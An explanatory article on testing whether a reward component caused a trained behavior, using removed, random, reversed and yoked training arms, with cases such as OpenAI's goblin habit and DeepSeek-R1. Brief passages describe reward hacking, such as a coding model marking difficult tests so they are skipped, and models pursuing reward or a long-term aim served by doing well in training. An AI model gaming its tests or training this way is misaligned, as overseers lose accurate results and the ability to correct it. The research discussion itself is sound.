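# Reversed and Randomized Rewards as Controls: Testing Whether an Incentive Causes a Trained Behavior

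## Rewards, trained behavior and the question of cause

Reversed and randomized rewards are controls for experiments in reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person scores what a model does and an algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. When a new behavior appears during training, researchers often attribute it to some part of the score. To test this, they repeat the training with that part reversed, replaced with random values, or made independent of what the model does, and check whether the behavior still appears.

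A typical claim of this sort concerns OpenAI's chat models, which began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors starting with GPT-5.1. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used to train "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Among answers to the same problem, this reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The company concluded that the reward had produced the habit and that later training had spread it.

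That explanation is probably right. The audit is good evidence that the reward favored the word, but neither the audit nor the order of events (reward first, goblins later) shows how much of the habit would have developed without the reward. Nerdy also came with a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, that called for playful language, and OpenAI acknowledges that the prompt explains part of the quirk. Creature words were also in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which mentioned creatures more than its predecessor even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data together, so a later decline could come from either step. Training runs with the same prompts, data and length, some with the original reward and some with a reward that penalized goblins instead of favoring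 them, would help identify the cause, but the post describes no such runs.

### The working vocabulary

Training changes the *policy*, the rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains this with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, and the action is turning the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number, +1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy turns the heater on and off mostly at random. Over many trials, the choices that led to reward become more likely. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself.

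The reward is often a sum of separately computed parts, called *reward components*. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on an equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, which the model received for putting its reasoning inside designated tags. For a later model, the company added a third component, the proportion of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. Most claims that the reward caused a behavior are about one component rather than the whole sum.

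The accuracy part of the reward uses *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, but nobody grades the reasoning. This leaves room for *reward hacking*, which is earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model that has to pass a set of tests might mark the difficult ones so that the test program skips them.

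A *seed* is the number that fixes a training run's random draws, such as which answers the model samples. Two runs with the same reward but different seeds produce different models, so a difference between two runs may be due to chance. For this reason, *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a study of models trained to play board and card games, counts training seeds rather than test games as replicates. Playing another hundred games with the same trained model gives more information about that model, but not about how another run would turn out.

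*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is the algorithm DeepSeek-R1-Zero used, and a popular one in RLVR generally. For each prompt the model writes a group of *G* answers, each answer receives a reward *r*, and the algorithm computes an *advantage* for each:

$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

where *m* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction changes the likelihood more. If only the first of four answers is correct, the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0). Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is about 0.43 when calculated by dividing by *G*, as in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). The advantages are then about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58.

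The formula has three consequences that matter for questions of cause. Only differences within the group count, so four correct answers, or four wrong ones, all get an advantage of zero. The algorithm also uses only the total reward. If correctness earns 1 and brevity earns 1, a long correct answer and a short wrong one both total 1 and get the same advantage, regardless of which component the reward came from. And, as Chen and colleagues note, every token in an answer receives the advantage of the whole answer, so if a correct solution that gets +1.73 mentions a goblin, the tokens that mention it get +1.73 too.

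### Four other routes to the same behavior

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good second case because the behavior was welcome. Its answers grew longer during training, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became common in its reflections. DeepSeek-AI attributed this to the incentives, saying that the model had developed its strategies by itself without being taught how to solve problems. The incentive people have in mind is the accuracy reward. If that reward wasn't the cause, what else could have produced the longer answers and the frequent use of "wait"?

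Another reward component could have caused the behavior. The format reward was given for a marked-off section of reasoning, and a model that has learned to produce this section every time may write more in it. When the total reward has two or three components, training will increase a behavior that goes along with any of them, and people tend to attribute the increase to the most prominent one.

The training data or the prompts may also cause a trained behavior. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's prompt template, for example, described an assistant that first thinks about the reasoning process and then gives the answer. Ordinary training settings are another possible cause. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that response length and performance both jumped at step 8,200, when the team raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The reward was the same before and after, so although it may have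 been necessary for the jump, it can't explain the jump's timing.

Each update also changes weights that serve many behaviors at once, so after thousands of updates a model will differ from its starting point in ways the reward did not specify. Comparing a trained model with the untrained one therefore mixes the effect of the reward's content with the effect of being trained at all. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, addresses this by keeping reference copies of a model that go through the updates shared by all conditions, with the reward-driven part set to zero.

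The last and most misleading route is through habits the model already has. A model can only receive reward for answers it writes, and it writes what pretraining has made likely. If almost any update strengthens what is already likely, an old habit will grow even if the reward doesn't favor it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes how this can happen when coin tosses decide the reward. The prompt elicits a useful behavior, and some of the random updates reinforce it.

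One proposed mechanism for amplifying a model's existing habits is clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that stops pushing a token upward once its probability has risen by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60% in one update, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this asymmetry explains why certain models improved at mathematics when trained on randomly assigned rewards. Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. Whatever the mechanism, writing "wait" could well be such a habit, since a model pretrained on a large body of text has presumably seen many worked solutions in which the writer stops and reconsiders. Repeating the training with new seeds would not solve the problem, because drift without a direction tends to average out over repeated runs, but an amplified habit will recur and look exactly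 like an effect of the reward.

### The comparison runs and their many names

To tell these routes apart, researchers change the component under suspicion and hold the rest fixed. Each condition of such an experiment is an *arm*, a set of training runs that share the same reward rule. The *original arm* uses the reward whose effect is in question. Against it one can set four others:

- The *removed arm* leaves the component out and keeps everything else, which machine-learning researchers call an ablation.
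- The *random arm* replaces the component with values that do not depend on what the model did.
- The *reversed arm* rewards what the component used to penalize and penalizes what it used to reward.
- The *yoked arm* gives each run the rewards that another run earned, whatever it does itself.

Suppose answers got shorter after a team added a bonus for brevity. If they get just as short in runs where the bonus goes to longer answers, the direction of the bonus did not shorten them. If they get longer in those runs, the bonus can affect length, which supports the team's explanation that rewarding brevity made the original answers shorter.

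The practice has no standard name, so someone searching the literature has to try several terms. "Inverted-incentive control" describes the reversed case well enough but is not an established term. Luan and colleagues write of a "reward-direction control" and a "sign-reversed" reward. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), which puts past attempts and their rewards into the model's prompt, labels its conditions "Flipped", "Random" and "Trajectory Only", the last of which removes the rewards. *Spurious Rewards* popularized "spurious" for any reward with little, no or even negative correlation with the correct answer, including both random and reversed rewards. Schulz took "yoked" from research on animal learning, where it describes an animal whose outcomes depend on a partner's actions. He calls the partner "contingent" because *contingency* is the dependence of reward on the learner's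 own behavior.

*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) calls one condition a "placebo", which implies an inert treatment. The paper initially assumed the placebo was neutral but later corrected that assumption.

Papers use the word "random" for different procedures. Chen and colleagues define "random reward" as a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. The "random-reward control" in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) draws its rewards uniformly at random, while *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* draws them from the distribution of rewards that actually occurred. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) use "random annotations". They replace the answer key, for example with a random whole number between 1 and 1,000, and let the checking program run as usual. The reward still depends on what the model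 wrote, though not in a useful way, so this is not a random arm by the definition above.

### What a reward pays for and what a model pursues

People who say that a reward caused a behavior often also mean that the model now wants what it was rewarded for. This second claim needs different evidence.

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. In the training levels used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The trained agent ran skillfully to the right end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and still ran to the end. The agent had been rewarded for reaching the coin but had learned to reach the end of the level, which during training was always where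 the coin was.

A reversed arm for this game would penalize the agent for touching the coin. The agent would presumably stop running to the right, and we could fairly conclude that the coin reward had caused the running. But we still wouldn't know whether the original agent had been pursuing the coin or the wall. Testing that requires moving the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also moved it during training, and agents that had encountered the coin in a wider range of positions were able to handle new ones.

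In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a trained agent need not represent the reward, let alone seek it. Training that selects for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it. For example, if the goal is the only red object around, training an agent to reach the goal also trains it to reach red objects. Turner's argument concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly from its rewards, a family that includes GRPO.

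Mallen and Shlegeris develop the idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model (a second model trained to grade answers), and they describe several motivations that would earn the maximum reward. The agent might pursue reward itself, it might have a long-term aim for which doing well in training is useful, or it might have a patchwork of narrow habits that together happen to score perfectly. The reward alone doesn't determine which of these training produces, and Mallen and Shlegeris expect the leanings left by pretraining to strongly influence the result.

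*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *reward-seeking* for one of those outcomes, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, though the two are easy to confuse. A model can hack its reward by skipping every difficult test out of a fixed habit, without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave impeccably for as long as it believes that good behavior scores well.

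## Stating the causal claim and choosing the comparison runs

Researchers can test whether a reward component changed a model's behavior without knowing the model's goals, but the claim has to be precise enough to be proved wrong. "The brevity bonus made the answers short" is too vague because it doesn't specify how short, compared with what, or in which models. A testable claim specifies the component, the behavior and its measure, the comparison, and the range of models and tasks. An example is "In this model, trained on competition mathematics, a brevity bonus of weight 0.1 raises the share of answers under 300 tokens, compared with runs that differ only in having no bonus."

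Vagueness about any of these can hide a wrong conclusion. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* describes a model trained to refuse to act on an analysis when the evidence for it is inadequate. Correct refusals rose from 25% to 100% over two stages of training, imitation of example answers and then GRPO with a reward, but the model had already reached 100% after the imitation stage. The result therefore supports a claim about the whole recipe but not about the reward. The choice of measure also mattered. An automatic judge marked 56.2% of the placebo condition's responses correct, while model raters that were not told the condition accepted only 5%.

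*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) compares two runs that shared the pretrained model, data order, optimizer and schedule, and differed only in whether the reward required the answer to follow a requested marker. A contrast between answer formats was +64.14 points with the requirement and −6.52 without it. A stricter version of the measure gave +30.78 and −1.14. Each reward had only one training run, so some of the gap may be due to the seed.

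Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, found that random rewards noticeably raised one Qwen model's accuracy on a popular mathematics benchmark but had little effect on a Llama model, or even harmed it. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have memorized, random rewards did not reliably improve accuracy. A claim about language models or mathematics in general would therefore have been too broad.

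### Cause as a difference between training runs

These experiments assume that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way will change E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a drug example to explain why the change must be made in the right way. Giving patients an inert drug may still help them through a placebo effect, in which case recovery depends on the act of giving the drug and not on the drug itself. A proper intervention on C affects E only through C and leaves the other causes of E unchanged.

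A team that removes a brevity bonus and also deletes "be concise" from the prompt has not made a proper intervention on the bonus. OpenAI's goblin fix had the same problem because it also combined two changes. The encyclopedia entry also defines a causal effect relative to background circumstances, since the same change in a cause may have a larger or smaller effect in different circumstances. For a reward, the background includes the model, the prompts, the training algorithm and the other reward components.

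Reversing a reward replaces the rule that computes it, rather than setting it to a fixed value. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of change a soft intervention. The paper uses a diagram of a decision problem to work out what an optimal policy would respond to. That kind of analysis can show that an incentive exists, but a training run may stop well short of the optimum, and it may change habits that make no difference to the reward. So even if a reward clearly favors brevity, we still need an experiment to find out whether it made the answers shorter.

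The intervention also has to come before training. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. If someone converted a heater into a cooler, the existing thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew of the change would have built a different one. Most trained policies are like the thermostat in that they would behave differently only if someone retrained them, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, and generally not the policy it produces. Reversing the reward of a finished model changes only its score. Each arm therefore needs its own training run, from the same starting model, with the altered reward in place from the first update.

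### The arms as versions of one equation

Write the total reward for an answer as

$$r = r_0 + w \cdot c$$

where *c* is the component in question, *w* is its weight, and *r*₀ is the rest of the reward. In the brevity example, *r*₀ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *c* is 1 for a short answer and 0 otherwise. The arms then differ as follows:

| Arm | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Original | *r*₀ + *w*·*c* |
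| Removed | *r*₀ |
| Reversed | *r*₀ − *w*·*c* |
| Random | *r*₀ + *w*·*z*, where *z* is noise unrelated to the answer |
| Yoked | the total reward that another run earned |
| Untrained model | none, because there are no updates |

Sometimes the component is the entire reward, as when a model trains on correctness alone. Then *r*₀ is zero, so the removed arm has no reward to learn from and is practically the same as the untrained model. The reversed reward is usually written as 1 − *c*, which differs from −*c* only by a constant that GRPO cancels when it subtracts the group mean. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out, 1 − *c* still uses information about correctness. It therefore trains the model to be wrong, unlike a random reward, which gives the model no information about correctness.

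Under GRPO, lowering *w* can leave the incentive just as strong, so it is not a reliable substitute for removing the component. Suppose all four answers to a problem are wrong and only one is short. With *w* = 0.1, the rewards are (0.1, 0, 0, 0) and the advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. With *w* = 1, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Removing the component (*w* = 0) makes them all zero.

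Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a small extra reward for predicting the next observation in agents that do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The agents succeeded in 49.5% of tasks without the extra reward but ended at 1% or below with it, whether its weight was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. A researcher who compared only those three weights would have concluded that the extra reward made no difference.

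### What each explanation predicts

If a behavior became more common in the original arm, the incentive may have caused the increase, but two of the other routes described earlier could also explain it: another component in *r*₀, or any updating at all.

Another possibility is that the behavior appears whenever the reward depends on the feature, whether the reward favors or penalizes it. A length component could lower accuracy whether it favors short or long answers, because it competes with correctness. In people, measuring something can draw attention to it even if nobody is paid for it. *Security Incentivization* (2026), an experiment on programming students, controlled for this by giving both groups the same security and code-quality reports and basing each group's bonus on a different report. Seeing the security report therefore could not explain a difference between the groups, though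 the different structures of the two bonus formulas could still explain part of it.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work. "Up" and "down" are changes from the untrained model.

| Explanation | Original | Removed | Random | Reversed | Yoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This incentive | up | no change | no change | down | no change |
| Another component | up | up | up | up | no change |
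| Any updating at all | up | up | up | up | up |
| Mere presence of the feature in the reward | up | no change | no change | up | no change |

All four explanations predict a rise in the original arm, so comparing it with the untrained model can't decide between them.

If the behavior doesn't rise in the removed arm, neither another component nor updating in general can explain its rise under the original reward. The explanation could still be either the incentive or the mere presence of the feature. The random arm separates the explanations in the same way, and it is essential when the component is the entire reward, because the removed arm then has no updates and can't show what updating alone would do.

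Only the incentive explanation predicts that the behavior will fall in the reversed arm. If the behavior rises there too, that arm can't distinguish among the other three explanations. The yoked arm is needed to distinguish the effect of another reward component from the effect of updating in general, because it breaks the link between the model's behavior and every component at once. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results across the removed, reversed and yoked arms.

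Removing a component can leave two explanations equally plausible, as another of Wang's experiments shows. The agents were given an extra text-prediction exercise, without reward, in which they learned to predict their next observation. Averaged over three seeds, success rose from about 47% to 60.9%. But when the exercise used shuffled observations or random words instead, success averaged 66.2%, so the gain apparently came from the extra training and not from what the agents learned about their world. Removing the exercise could not have shown this, because the gain would disappear under either explanation.

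The "no change" entries for the random arm are an idealization, because the variation that noise adds to the reward can itself do damage. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with noise of the same variance, success fell from 49.5% to 23.4%, though it never got stuck at zero as it did with the real prediction reward. The placebo in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping*, which scrambled the pairing of claims and answers, did more damage, raising the share of well-formed claims the model rejected from 8.9% before training to 91.1%. If the placebo had been the only comparison, the real training would have looked responsible for a difference that the placebo partly created. An experiment with a random arm should therefore also include a removed arm or the untrained model as a comparison.

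### Directional and non-directional effects

Real results are usually mixtures. An incentive might account for most of a change while updating in general accounts for the rest. Let *B*₊, *B*₋ and *B*₀ be the rates of the behavior in the original, reversed and removed arms. The directional effect *D* and the non-directional effect *N* are

$$D = \frac{B_+ - B_-}{2}, \qquad N = \frac{B_+ + B_-}{2} - B_0$$

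Suppose 70% of answers are short in the original arm, 20% in the reversed arm and 40% in the removed arm. Then *D* is 25 points and *N* is 5. If *U* is the rate in the untrained model, the whole change in the original arm is

$$B_+ - U = (B_0 - U) + N + D$$

With *U* at 35%, the total rise is 35 points. Of these, 5 occur without the bonus (*B*₀ − *U*), 5 occur whichever way the bonus points (*N*), and 25 depend on its direction (*D*), matching the rows of the table. *D* measures the effect of the incentive, *N* measures the effect of the feature's mere presence, and *B*₀ − *U* combines the effects of the other components and of updating in general.

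The arithmetic works for any three rates, but this interpretation assumes that the reversed component pushes the behavior down about as hard as the original pushes it up. Engineers use the same calculation to check for curvature. According to NIST's *Response surface designs*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards institute, there is no evidence of pure quadratic curvature if the response at the center of a range is about equal to the average of the responses at the outer settings. *N* is the gap between that average and the response at the center. When *N* isn't zero, the two directions had unequal effects, which may have several causes.

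One common reason is that a rate can't fall below zero. Suppose 2% of answers mention goblins in the removed arm, 30% in the original arm and none in the reversed arm. Then *D* is 15 points and *N* is 13, so nearly half of the 28-point rise looks non-directional. Yet the incentive could have caused the whole rise, because the rate in the reversed arm could be at most 2 points lower than in the removed arm.

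A reversed reward may also have a much larger effect than the original. Luan and colleagues trained Connect Four players on the outcome of the game, and in some arms added a reward for individual moves. The players won 57.2% of games without the added reward, 46.7% with it and 2.8% with its sign reversed. The original reward therefore lowered the win rate by about 10 points, and the reversed one lowered it by about 54. *D* is about 22 points and *N* about −32, and *N* could be misread as a 32-point loss from rewarding individual moves in either direction. When the effects are this unequal, the three win rates should be reported along with *D* and *N*.

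### Sufficient, necessary, or setting the direction

"The reward caused it" can mean that the reward component was sufficient (adding it produces the behavior), that it was necessary (without it the behavior would not have appeared), or that it set the direction (reversing it reverses the behavior). One of these claims can be true while another is false, and they need different evidence.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define necessity and sufficiency as probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the effect would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred.

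Suppose the behavior appears in 80% of original runs and 30% of removed runs, with enough runs to trust these figures. By Tian and Pearl's formulas, the probability of necessity is at least (0.8 − 0.3)/0.8, or about 63%, and the probability of sufficiency is at least (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 71%. These are lower bounds because the component might prevent the behavior in some runs while producing it in others. If it never prevents the behavior, both probabilities equal these bounds.

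If training is exactly reproducible, a researcher can rerun it with the same seed but without the component, and see what would have happened in that run. Medicine has no equivalent, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Whether a factor is necessary or sufficient depends on the rest of the setup. In Wang's ALFWorld experiments, success collapsed when three factors were combined: the prediction reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and groups in which every attempt failed. Success was 49.5% without the reward, 51.6% without the division, and 39.6% without the failed groups. So each factor was necessary, and none was sufficient without the others. But the failed groups were not necessary in WebShop, a shopping simulation with graded scores, where the prediction reward still brought success down to 1% or less even though groups of uniform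 failures do not form.

A reward component may be sufficient and necessary for a behavior in a given setup without setting the behavior's direction. For example, a length component might lower accuracy whichever length it favors. A component may also set the direction without being necessary. If rewarding correctness already favors short answers, the model will produce them without a brevity bonus, but a strong enough bonus for long answers would reverse the trend.

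### Choosing arms on a small budget

The untrained model should always be included because it requires only an evaluation. If the budget covers two training arms, the choice depends on the claim. The original and reversed arms are the better pair for testing whether the incentive steers the behavior. When the effects are symmetric, the gap between these arms is twice the gap between the original and removed arms, so detecting it takes about a quarter as many runs. The original and removed arms are the right pair for testing whether the behavior would have appeared anyway, or for deciding whether to drop the component. The reversed arm can't replace the removed arm in these cases. For example, Luan and colleagues' added reward beat its reversed version by 44 points, but the players did better with no added reward.

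The original, removed and reversed arms are a good choice for a three-arm experiment because they are enough to calculate *D* and *N*. Comparing the other two arms with the removed arm also shows which of them changed the behavior. Schulz's yoked experiment needed a similar baseline. Copies of a model whose rewards depended on their own answers later learned a new task faster than their yoked twins. Copies that had received no reward learned about as fast as the yoked ones, so the difference came mostly from the benefit of controlling rewards rather than the harm of lacking control.

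Researchers with several suspect components should avoid testing every combination. With three settings per component, three components require 27 arms and four require 81. NIST recommends two outer settings plus a center point to check for curvature with far fewer arms. For a single component, the outer settings are the reversed and original arms, and the center point is the removed arm.

The main exception is when the component makes up the entire reward. The untrained model then replaces the removed arm, and the third arm should be random. If the behavior rises in the removed and reversed arms as well as in the original, the next arm to run is the yoked one, because the remaining possible causes are another reward component and the effect of updating the model in general.

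## What removing a component shows: ablation and randomization in machine learning

The removed arm is an ablation, the most familiar of these controls in machine learning. Researchers retrain a system without one of its parts and attribute any drop in performance to the missing part. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits the computer scientist Allen Newell with bringing the term to technical systems. The reasoning comes from lesion studies in neuroscience. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), if damage to a brain region impairs some behavior, researchers assume that the region helps to produce it.

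In an ablation, researchers either disable part of a trained network and test it right away, or train a new network without that part. The results can differ because a network can adapt to the missing part during training. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) examined this by damaging trained networks and then training them further to see whether they recovered. A reward component can be tested only in the second way. The run without the component therefore shows what training could not achieve in its absence, which may be less than the component contributed when it was present.

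### How ablations changed the credit for past advances

Ablation became part of good scientific practice in the late 2010s, when several papers found that researchers had credited the wrong parts of their systems. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticized researchers for often proposing many changes at once without testing them separately, when sometimes only one had produced the gain. It cites a reassessment of language models which found that a series of improvements attributed to new architectures came from better tuning, and that a design hardly modified since 1997 performed best.

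Reinforcement learning had a worse version of this problem. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran three public implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, with the same settings on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. They also ran one implementation ten times with different random seeds and split the runs into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds differed. Researchers running an ablation with five runs per arm could see the same kind of difference and attribute it to the component they removed.

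Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, then asked why PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping, outperformed the older TRPO. The usual answer was clipping. But the standard PPO code also contained nine details that the original paper barely mentioned, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without such details, using at least 80 agents for each estimate. The average scores on three simulated robots were:

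| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Hopper, the details raised PPO's score by 17% and TRPO's by 21%, while switching algorithms changed the score by 5% at most. A version of PPO without clipping scored 831 on Humanoid, slightly more than standard PPO, but scored about 400 points lower than standard PPO on Walker2d. Removing a single component can mislead because the effect of the algorithm depends on what else is in the system. On Humanoid, PPO beats TRPO when neither has the details and loses to it when both do.

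Those studies are old, and their robots differ greatly from language models. In 2025, *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* still found that researchers used "ablation study" for a wide range of experiments, often to justify a design choice they had already made. Research on rewards for language models now often tests more than removal. For example, in *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on correct, random, incorrect and format-only rewards and tested them on mathematics and logic. The number of repetitions still varies widely. One experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* used 32 seeds per condition, whereas the comparison of marker rewards in *Learned Reporting Preferences* had one training run for each reward.

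### What removal leaves open

Lipton and Steinhardt favored ablation but also called it "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". With rewards, one reason is that two components can be redundant. Suppose a team gives one bonus of 1 for brevity and another for staying within a token budget, and the same answers earn both. In a group of four wrong answers, only the first is short. The rewards are (2, 0, 0, 0), and GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of +1.73. Removing either bonus leaves rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0) and the same advantages. A researcher who removed each bonus in turn would conclude that neither mattered, although together they supply the whole incentive.

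Reversing one bonus cancels the other, so the rewards become (0, 0, 0, 0) and the push toward short answers disappears. The researcher learns that the bonus had some effect, but this works only because the bonuses are equal. If the reversed bonus were worth 0.5 and the other 1, the short answer would still be 0.5 ahead, and dividing by the standard deviation would restore the full +1.73. The safe test is to remove the bonuses separately and together, which takes four arms. Randomizing one bonus doesn't solve the problem, because the other still rewards short answers. Ablations of finished networks have a similar problem. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, single neurons often encode several concepts, and performance tends to decline gradually as parts fail, so disabling one part reveals little about its role.

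Removing a component also changes the scale and density of the reward, or how much and how often answers differ in reward. Without a brevity bonus, groups in which every answer is wrong produce no update, so the model trained without the bonus learns from fewer prompts. In other groups, removal strengthens the effect of the remaining components. For example, a group might have one correct long answer, one wrong short answer and two wrong long ones, with correctness and brevity each worth 1. The correct answer's advantage is +1 with the bonus and +1.73 without it. If accuracy improves without the bonus, the cause may be this stronger push toward correctness rather than any harm from short answers.

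A random arm keeps most of the competition between answers. If one of the four answers gets the bonus at random, the correct answer's advantage averages about +1.18, much closer to the original +1. With the bonus reversed, the advantage is +1.41. In both arms, groups of wrong answers still produce updates. Differences in scale alone can have large effects. Henderson and colleagues found that multiplying the reward by less than 0.01 stopped one algorithm from learning to run at all, and Engstrom and colleagues found that reward scaling was among the details needed for PPO's best scores.

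No change is the hardest result to interpret. The component may have been inert, perhaps because it hardly ever differed between answers to the same prompt, or it may have had the expected influence but been outweighed by something stronger. Reversal helps when the behavior is near its limit. If correctness alone makes 98% of answers short, a brevity bonus can raise that share by at most 2 percentage points, but a bonus for long answers could lower it by up to 98. If reversal has no effect either, the component could still be inert or outweighed. Noise of the same size can then partly distinguish the two. If it disturbs training, as Wang's noise reward did in ALFWorld, a signal of that size can affect the model, and there must be another reason the component changed nothing. A more direct approach is to remove everything that could have outweighed the component.

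### Keeping only the suspected component

The total reward in this test is *w*·*c*, without *r*₀. This tests whether the component is sufficient, whereas the removed arm tests whether it is necessary. A component that looked useless among stronger ones may work fairly well alone, and one considered minor may reproduce most of the result.

The best-known example concerns length. Training on human preferences usually starts with a reward model that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and models trained this way tend to write longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

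$$R(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1 \right|$$

The length-only reward is highest when the answer has exactly *L* tokens, a target between 120 and 250 depending on the dataset. Simulated judges then compared the trained models with the starting model. On three datasets, the models trained with the length-only reward won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, while those trained with the usual reward model won 58%, 58% and 63%.

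Singhal and colleagues tested whether the judges simply liked long answers by sampling eight answers from the starting model and submitting the longest. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. So training toward a length must have improved the answers in other ways too. This improvement depended on the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without it, the length-only win rates on two of the three datasets fell to 53% and 51%. Longer answers alone therefore don't fully explain the gains, but the experiment showed that the gains didn't require the reward model's judgments about content.

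Two rewards can reach the same win rate in different ways, so equal win rates don't show that ordinary training worked by making answers longer. Singhal and colleagues tested this separately by comparing answers of similar length before and after ordinary training. Only 2% of the improvement in reward remained on WebGPT and 27% on a dialogue dataset, but 53% remained on technical questions. They also trained models with a penalty for length. On the dialogue data, the penalized model won 44% of comparisons against the ordinary one, about midway between the starting model's 37% and parity, so some of the gain survived. On the other two datasets, training with the penalty did not raise the reward. The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and reward models from 2023, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems.

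Format is the corresponding suspect in RLVR. In *Mirage or Method?*, a reward for format alone raised a Qwen model's accuracy on one set of rule-based reasoning problems from 27.2% to 37.2%. Taken alone, this would suggest that learning the format was worth 10 points. But random rewards raised accuracy to 53.6% and rewards for incorrect answers to 60.8%, against 82.4% for correct ones. A format-only arm that does worse than noise is poor evidence that format caused anything. On a set of synthetic logic puzzles, the format reward left accuracy at 1.5%, while the correctness reward raised it to 42.6%. A keep-only arm needs a random arm beside it, for the same reason that the original arm does. (The mathematics experiments with spurious rewards also included a format arm.)

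*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested for format effects without training any models. Models trained on mathematics often score higher on general multiple-choice tests too, but answer format can account for much of a gain that seems to suggest broadly better reasoning. Some scoring programs read only the answers a model puts in a box, the usual notation for final answers in mathematics. On 500 science questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with such a program and 9.8 points when Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that also accepted answers in ordinary text. The gain shrank because the untrained model had already stated many correct answers outside the box.

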